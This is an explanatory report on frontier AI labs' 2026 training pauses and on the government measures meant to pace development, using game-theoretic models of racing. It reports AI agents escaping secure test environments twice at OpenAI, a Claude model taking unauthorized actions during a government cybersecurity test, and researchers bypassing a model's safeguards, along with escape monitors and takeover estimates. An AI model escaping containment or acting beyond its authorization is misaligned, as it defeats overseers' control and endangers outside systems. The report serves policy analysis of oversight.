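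Publishing the floors would not solve these problems and would create another. If a rival knew that Northgate would resume work when Northgate's lead fell below 3 months, the rival could hide its progress to keep Northgate waiting. Northgate could instead give its floor and measurement method to an outside evaluator, who would later check whether Northgate had followed them. But the evaluator would also need information about the rival.

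### When a lone pause could raise the risk

Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause alone is that the least careful companies would then set the pace. This is also the best argument for making a pause depend on a company's lead. In a simple example with invented numbers, a company called Northgate has a less careful rival, and only the leading company's model can cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if Northgate leads and 15% if its rival does. Northgate is currently 90% likely to keep its lead, so the overall risk is 6% (0.9 × 5% plus 0.1 × 15%).

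A pause would let Northgate improve its safeguards and cut its own risk to 3%. If the pause also raised the rival's chance of taking the lead from 10% to 40%, the overall risk would rise to 7.8%. If it raised that chance only to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 5.4%. The break-even point is 25%. Northgate therefore has to estimate how much a pause would help the rival and how much safer its own model would become, rather than refuse to pause merely because a rival might benefit.

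This calculation supports some lead conditions, but it relies heavily on one company's opinion of another. Northgate thinks its rival is three times as dangerous as itself, but the rival's managers may believe the same about Northgate and do the same calculation. Both companies would then continue, each convinced that it is protecting the public from the other. At most one of them can be right about which is more careful, and neither has much incentive to find out.

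Altman has publicly rejected the idea that competition excuses recklessness. In September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He added that companies should not train models without a strong case that those models will stay under human control. He didn't make either statement depend on rivals. But he also didn't say how much of a lead OpenAI would be willing to lose, so the company could still have an undisclosed minimum lead that it would not give up.

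### The choice as a prisoner's dilemma and as an assurance game

Axios calls the labs' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In such a game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The table shows a version with Northgate and an invented rival, Eastmoor. Higher numbers are better, and Northgate's payoff comes first in each pair.

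| Prisoner's dilemma | Eastmoor slows | Eastmoor races |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Northgate races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Eastmoor slows, Northgate gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Eastmoor races, Northgate gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So Northgate races whatever Eastmoor does. Eastmoor reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when each would have had 3 if both had slowed.

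But winning alone may not be worth 4, because a company that races ahead might lose control of its system or have it stolen. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if developers lack the time to make the next AIs safe, everyone loses, including the company that built them. Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 produces an assurance game.

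| Assurance game | Eastmoor slows | Eastmoor races |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Northgate races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now Northgate prefers to slow if Eastmoor slows, and to race if Eastmoor races. If it thinks Eastmoor will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. Two companies that would both prefer to slow together can still race if each sees only a 40% chance that the other will slow.

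A conditional promise ("we will slow if you do") can solve this problem if outsiders can verify it. Once an evaluator confirms that Eastmoor has slowed, Northgate has good reason to slow too. The companies need only reliable evidence, for instance about how much computing power each uses for research, and neither has to threaten the other.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Northgate can gain by racing even if it knows that Eastmoor has slowed. Eastmoor's promise to slow therefore has to include a commitment to resume as soon as it detects that Northgate is racing. Suppose the payoffs in the table are monthly and the arrangement lasts a year. If both slow throughout, Northgate gets 36. If Northgate races from the start and Eastmoor takes one month to notice and respond, Northgate gets 4 for that month and 1 for each of the other eleven, or 15 in total. If Eastmoor takes nine months, Northgate gets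 39, which is more than it would get if both slowed.

Even fast detection doesn't help if Northgate starts racing in the last month, because Eastmoor has no time to respond. A race to build a decisive technology may have a last month like this, though the companies might not recognize it at the time. The AI Futures Project thinks risk assessments trusted by every company could turn the race into a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which might let companies slow down in small steps. It also considers this very fragile, because any one company could set all the others racing again.

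The wording of the promise matters in either game. Suppose Northgate and Eastmoor each promise to slow once they have strong evidence that the other is already acting safely. Both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises, because neither has met the other's condition. Anthropic's clause about competitors with strong safety measures would have this weakness if every company adopted it. To start a slowdown, one company has to go first or both have to commit to the same date.

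### What a formal model predicts about leads

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

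A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*, the leader can choose a safety level up to *g* higher than the follower's and still win. The follower can try to overtake by cutting its own precautions, but that makes winning more dangerous. Winning at safety level *s* is worth *s* to the follower, while letting the leader win at safety level *L* is worth (1 − *e*)*L*. The follower therefore stops cutting when its own safety level reaches (1 − *e*)*L*. Since the two teams' levels differ by *g*, *L* equals *g*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

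So a larger lead makes the race safer. With enmity at 0.8, a gap of 0.2 gives the winner a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling the gap to 0.4 lowers that chance to 50%, as does keeping the gap at 0.2 and halving the enmity to 0.4. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

This gives some support to the idea that a company should slow down when it is well ahead. But in the model, even a selfish leader slows down without a rule, because it loses nothing by using its whole lead for safety. A clause like Anthropic's matters only if a company would otherwise use its lead for something else, such as earning revenue or getting further ahead. The clause does not apply in a close race, where the model predicts the most danger.

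More surprisingly, the model shows that disaster can be more likely when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1. If two teams know neither team's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both capabilities, the average gap is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%. Teams that know they are nearly level take almost no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger.

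Publishing accurate estimates of every company's lead could therefore make a close race worse. The case for verifying promises to slow down still stands, because evidence that a rival has slowed is different from evidence that it is close behind. The model doesn't cover such promises, since each team chooses its safety level once and teams can't make agreements. It also leaves out theft of a rival's work and counts any safe victory as a success, no matter how much power the winner gains. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, supports competition partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. A lead large enough to make the race safe might give one company too much power.

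### The American lead over China

American companies and officials often make the same argument about countries. Axios reports that they fear a slowdown by the United States alone would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap.

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead in raw capabilities at about 4 to 8 months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. These figures are the forecasting group's judgments, and its proposal doesn't show how it derived them. It is plausible that catching up would take longer than the current lead, but how much longer depends on how much Chinese companies could do without American work to copy.

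A country's lead over foreign labs can be much larger than any one company's lead over its closest rival. Suppose Northgate is one month ahead of Eastmoor, another American lab, and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. Northgate can delay alone for only a month before Eastmoor catches up, but if both American labs slow down together, they have up to seven months before a Chinese lab catches up. A company with a small lead could therefore refuse in good faith to pause alone and still support a rule that also binds all its domestic rivals.

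Slowing down might shrink the lead over China by less than it seems. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out state-backed hackers. If they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterward. Slowing their research could leave them with a larger lead when it matters most, but only if they use the time to improve security quickly.

Even a year may not be enough to make AI safe. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China might lower the chance to 40%. A lead condition can limit safety because a country that slows down only while it is ahead accepts whatever risk remains when its lead runs out.

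Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down. He expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Carlsmith also worries about unwisely giving ground to authoritarian governments, but still sees a strong case for building the ability to slow down.

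A government that adopted the fallback of going "as slowly as possible without losing" would still have to choose a minimum lead and estimate its current one. Suppose the US government believes China needs 12 months to catch up and wants to keep a 3-month lead. It could then delay by up to 9 months. If China really needs only 6, the United States would end up 3 months behind. A cautious government might plan for the shorter estimate and delay by only 3 months, but it would then give up 6 months of safety work if the longer estimate was right.

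## How companies decided to slow down in 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally halted or delayed some of their training twice, despite competition. Each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long.

| Slowdown | What prompted it | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face breach and test results for Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
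| Anthropic, announced around September 2 | Two incidents reported in late July | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, reported September 26 | A second escape by its agents | Training of its most advanced models | About a month, judging by the announcements |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; until misuse filters improve for release |

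### OpenAI's two pauses

In its first slowdown, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its training environments and attacked them itself to look for weaknesses. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In the meantime, it used smaller runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the large run would produce a well-behaved model. It also disabled the unreleased prototype that had taken part in the breach, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

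Part of this slowdown followed the Critical clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. After its August 7 finding about Astra, the company paused some internal work on the model but kept testing it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* describes. Management chose the two-week period and decided to stop reinforcement learning while keeping smaller runs going, none of which the clause specified.

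It is also unclear how much the breach contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But according to Axios, Altman had said around the time of the July letter that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

Outsiders could check very little of this. By the time Reuters published *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI had not answered questions about when the slowdown began. Without a start date, outsiders cannot tell whether the pause lasted two weeks or whether it fell in a period when little training was due anyway. The government knew somewhat more. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra,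 but this notice alone did not confirm that OpenAI carried out the plan.

OpenAI's second pause suggests that it had resumed training too early. On the weekend of September 19, its agents again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient, and that the company paused training again. On October 23, OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

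In August, OpenAI judged its own environments safe enough for some training to go ahead, and the agents escaped about a month later. A stricter condition for resuming might have required an outside team to try to break out 200 times and fail every time. Even that test could miss a route that a stronger model would find. A ban on internet access is easier to verify, because an inspector can test for a connection without judging how capable the model is.

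### Anthropic's pause over the summer

Anthropic disclosed its pause only after the fact, saying at the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The company's explanation was that the model kept assuming it was in a simulation even after it met evidence that it was on the live internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

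Anthropic's remedies resembled OpenAI's. It built a system that scans a model's actions, ends the task if the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, and alerts a person. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers had been moving to security work since April, before the incidents.

Neither delay clause in Anthropic's policy can have required this pause, because Anthropic says it did not meet its research threshold until November. Anthropic brought in METR to review the incidents. That review could show what went wrong with the model, but it would not necessarily establish which training runs stopped or when.

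### The measures of November 30

Amodei (2026) explained the next slowdown much more fully in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

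Other work continued with fewer people. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company said it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

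Anthropic delayed because it had decided that training the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay, so a rule that made labs stop after an incident would not have produced it.

Anthropic's own policy probably would not have led to the slowdown either. The company had announced that it met its research threshold, but Amodei wrote in the same essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacked the clear lead that one delay clause requires. The other clause stops applying if even one competitor with a similar model can't show that its model is safe. Without those clauses, Anthropic would have had only its general discretion to pause.

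The rule that fits best is a safety gate, under which a lab does not begin pretraining until security and alignment reach a stated level. Anthropic's explanation describes such a gate, but the company seems to have raised the required level and concluded that it fell short in the same decision. Nobody who had read its policy in October could have predicted the delay. A gate also sets no fixed length for a delay. If Northgate's security team finished its work in three weeks, a gate would let training start then, while a six-week minimum would delay it another three weeks. Anthropic's six weeks may have been an estimate of how long the work would take, in which case its delay would be equivalent to a gate.

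Outsiders also had trouble confirming the motive. Over the previous weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, and in a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed weaknesses they had found in cryptography. This gave people a second possible explanation that they could not rule out, though it doesn't contradict Amodei. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested a third explanation, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that such a public deception would probably provoke a whistleblower.

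### How much the six-week delay slows progress

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland reported that the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the delay to dangerous capabilities was only two to three days. A company that releases a model six weeks late loses much of a short lead in finished products, but the forecasters were estimating when dangerous AI would arrive, and much of the work leading to it continues while one pretraining run is delayed.

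The main assumption behind the estimate is that research continues during the delay. If Northgate's researchers find methods during the six weeks that make training 20% more efficient, the run that starts in January gets 20% more out of the same chips than the November run would have. The chips may also have been useful for experiments during the delay. The estimated loss of two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so the model in effect assumes that a lab makes up nearly all of the lost time.

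The estimate covers only the delayed run. It leaves out the transfer of staff, which could also slow capabilities, and the 14-day wait, which the group expects to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up as AI research accelerates. The mathematician Häggström (2026) judged the wait more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

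Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. If it succeeds, the January model will be better behaved and harder to steal, even if equally dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they would have. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic's staff use the time, which outsiders can't see.

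### What embedded evaluators can verify

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Their access would be ongoing and would not depend on whether rivals did the same. He named METR as an example of a suitable organization. The evaluators are supposed to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

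Someone with this access could settle several questions about the November delay. Computing logs would show whether pretraining began before January. Planning documents from the autumn would show whether Anthropic had scheduled a run for November, and so whether the delay was part of a normal cycle. The 14-day wait is also fairly easy to check with the date training finished and a record of who used the model afterward. The evaluators would still have to interpret some of the promise's wording. For example, if a safety researcher uses the new model to fix software that the capabilities teams also rely on, it is debatable whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

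It is much harder to verify that Anthropic has reached its "higher standard" of security and alignment. Suppose an evaluator at Northgate finds that the number of employees who can copy the model's weights has fallen from 200 to 40. That is an improvement, but the evaluator can't determine whether it is enough to resume training unless somebody has specified a maximum. Without a threshold, evaluators can confirm what a company did and give their opinion of whether it was sufficient, but they can't report that the company has passed or failed.

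Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The comparison supports giving evaluators access, but bank supervisors can also check a bank against minimum capital levels, and their regulator can compel it to act. The evaluators Amodei describes verify, report and help assess, but have no power to stop a training run. The public may also not learn everything the evaluators learn, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed.

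### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about pacing

Both companies say publicly that they want coordination and are willing to act before it arrives. They endorsed the July letter as companies within hours of its publication, and OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI described its two-week pause as evidence that it was pacing model development. This is a loose use of "pacing", since one company's pause does not set the speed of the whole frontier.

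Anthropic wrote in its September disclosure that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". It probably included "lawful" because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei also wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

OpenAI's most specific proposal came in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would be based on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, and on other measurements. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options,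 so a lower number means a better model.

This outline contains more of a decision rule than anything either company said about its own pauses. It has a quantity, a response and the beginnings of a condition for resuming. It still needs a number, a milestone and somebody to decide when developers have reached them. Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties:

- It is hard to compare perplexity across labs.
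- The measure is only loosely connected to tests that tell people what to do.
- It misses advances outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

The third difficulty is a serious one, because OpenAI's own August pause concerned reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a lab could also cheat by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its perplexity would be higher than its abilities warranted. They considered a simple version of the limit, in which labs train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, and concluded that it would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing.

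### Are ad hoc slowdowns worth having?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step but told Fortune that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventive controls. OpenAI's second escape, less than three weeks after Fortune published his remarks, suggests he was right about OpenAI's controls. Anthropic's November delay met part of his objection, since the company acted before an incident and gave an approximate end date. But the delay was no more predictable than the earlier pauses, and it covered only one company.

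One argument for voluntary steps is that they test methods a later rule could use. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and Lifland values it partly as practice. A company that tries the wait will learn, for example, whether it can say exactly when a model's training is finished, which legislators would need to know before writing a waiting period into law.

Amodei's larger argument is for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and something like market pressure then makes its rivals adopt them. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

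This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is less clear that a rival would give up six weeks of training to attract recruits. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race toward both better practices and superintelligence. Since he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, he thinks the improvement in practices doesn't justify the race to superintelligence. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

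The summer pauses are only weak evidence that when one company pauses, its rivals follow. Anthropic disclosed its pause two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but each company was responding to its own incidents, and the pauses may have overlapped.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause meant to put more pressure on rivals. One lab announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products, and resumes if others do not stop in response. Irving thinks this is easier to arrange than a coordinated pause, because the company can define the halt to suit its existing teams and make the definition compatible with other companies' later. He disputes that a promise to pause only if others do is always easier to obtain, since it would require a company to act on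 ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. His own version requires a similar judgment about whether anyone has followed, but by then at least one lab has already stopped.

None of the 2026 slowdowns quite matched this design. Rivals could not respond to Anthropic's summer pause while it lasted, because they did not know about it. The November delay was public while it was under way, but Anthropic made ending it depend on the company's own security and alignment rather than on what other labs did.

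Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. The rise is almost no evidence of how investors would react if Anthropic stopped its research for a year, because a single day's price can move for many reasons and a delay that leaves research running costs shareholders little.

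## What governments ask for and who sets the threshold

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to slow down. To make that decision for them, a government would need a measurement it could apply to every lab, a threshold at which action is required, and the legal power to stop a lab that continues past it. By the summer of 2026, the United States had some form of all three, but the power to stop a lab belonged to a separate arrangement from the measurement and threshold.

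### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It created a voluntary arrangement between government and companies that gives officials no legal power to stop the companies. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

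The order makes participation optional for developers. They can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", selected organizations that get the model early. Developers can also help choose those partners.

The order therefore contains a metric and a threshold, but a company whose model crosses the threshold is only invited to give the government access. The same section says that it authorizes no mandatory license or approval before release. Suppose the secret threshold is a score of 65 and Northgate's new model scores 70. Northgate gives the government access, and on day 20 the government's testers find that the model can shut down a water utility. They can tell Northgate, warn the utility and ask for a delay, but the order still allows Northgate to release the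 model on day 31. Northgate could also have offered only five days of access, or refused access altogether.

The order does little about the danger that prompted the employees' letter in July. A model that could do most of a lab's research would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. Strong research models probably will be good at hacking, since both kinds of work depend on programming, but the benchmark would not measure how much they speed up research. The 30 days also come just before release, by which time the lab may already have spent months using the model to build the next one.

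An earlier draft of the executive order would have required companies to give 90 days' access, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Requiring every American lab to wait would have left their leads over one another roughly unchanged, but a voluntary wait delays only the companies that accept it, so each has a reason to want it short.

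The Congressional Research Service told lawmakers in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. It warned that the reviews could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the reviews were too short to find the risks.

### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the administration had finalized the framework for these reviews but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House. Smaller labs were unhappy that the text stayed private, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The White House had still not published the framework as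 of September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a lab that knew the benchmark's tasks could train a model to fail them. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because the White House could publish how long a review takes, who sees the result and what officials do if it is bad without revealing any test questions. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has ignored a finding.

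By early October, the Commerce Department had used the voluntary reviews it manages for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

### How the government stopped a release anyway

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government cited national security. Anthropic said the restriction forced it to take both models down for all users, days after unveiling them.

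Anthropic traced the government's concern to Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. On June 30 the company announced that Fable 5 was widely available again, while only US organizations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the source for these details, also reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request.

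Executive Order 14409 did not prevent the ban, because it leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. But the government did not base the ban on any previously announced threshold. Many models have safeguards that a skilled attacker can get around, and nobody outside the government could have predicted which failure would lead to a ban or what a company would have to show to end one.

Export law is also a poor tool for slowing research. It controls who may access a technology, so a lab under such a ban could probably keep training the model and let its American staff use it.

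### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, after OpenAI's agents had escaped for a second time, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The document is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. From the accounts by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the layers are:

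1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment.
2. Staff inside the company with enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems.
3. Assessment by an outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews reports on the controls.

None of these layers limits how fast capabilities may advance or sets a level at which a company must slow down. The White House announced no means of enforcement, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the same words. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so the government has kept the option of going further.

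In early December the six companies accepted deadlines. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

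The minimum internal standards could serve as a kind of threshold, but each company writes its own. If Northgate's standard allows two escapes from a test environment per year and Eastmoor's allows none, an auditor could pass Northgate after two escapes and fail Eastmoor after one.

The companies also choose their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's independent assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but a company free to choose any auditor can still choose a lenient one.

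### Binding laws that leave the level to the company

Three American states and the European Union have gone further and passed laws. Each law lets a regulator punish a lab, but mostly for failing to publish, report or follow what it requires, and much less for building something too dangerous.

| Law | Who sets the danger level | What a regulator could penalize |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The company, in its published framework | Publishing no framework, breaking it, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or reporting a serious incident late |
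| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The company, in its published framework | Publishing no framework, or failing to report a serious incident within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | The company | From 2028, also failing to undergo an annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The company first, though the European Commission can object | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks, or refusing the Commission information or access |

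California's SB 53 lets large AI developers set their own risk thresholds. Each must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must then follow that framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, but these numbers determine only which companies must publish a framework. If a company raises one of its thresholds, it has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so the explanation can come after the model has passed the old threshold.

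Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. California would have a simple case against a lab that trained past a stated number, but a much harder one against a lab that had promised only "appropriate measures". Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that how California implements the law will matter well beyond the state. California could usefully treat a lab whose threshold nobody can measure as having set none.

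New York came closer to setting a limit of its own. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for that risk, but it would have let the state argue that a model was too dangerous even if the company had fully followed its own framework. The final amendments dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's. The act still requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

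Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits should make it harder for a company to misreport what it does. But where the law sets no level of acceptable risk, the company's own framework is the obvious standard for an auditor to use.

The European arrangement is the strictest of the four. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable tiers of capability for each danger. If it finds a risk unacceptable by those criteria, it has a duty to stop and may not simply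 proceed with development or release.

The European Commission does not have to accept a company's choice of criteria, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the EU AI Act itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But the Commission has no numerical threshold of its own, so it would have to show case by case that a company's criteria were too lax.

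### Do voluntary arrangements leave the threshold to the companies?

Critics of the voluntary track can argue as follows:

1. The labs share no common metric, so nobody can say that two of them have reached the same level.
2. No company has a duty to act on a bad result.
3. Any company can leave whenever it likes.
4. The evidence is private, so outsiders can't tell when a company should have acted.
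5. Therefore each company decides for itself at what level it will slow down.

The argument depends mostly on the missing duty to act, because a level that requires no response is only a warning. The other premises mainly explain why pressure from outsiders can't replace that duty. Officials, customers, courts and the press do put pressure on companies, so the argument holds only if this pressure doesn't amount to a threshold.

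The NSA's benchmark applies the same hacking test to every model that companies submit, so the claim that there is no common metric is too strong for hacking. The claim holds for automated AI research, for which the government has announced no comparable test.

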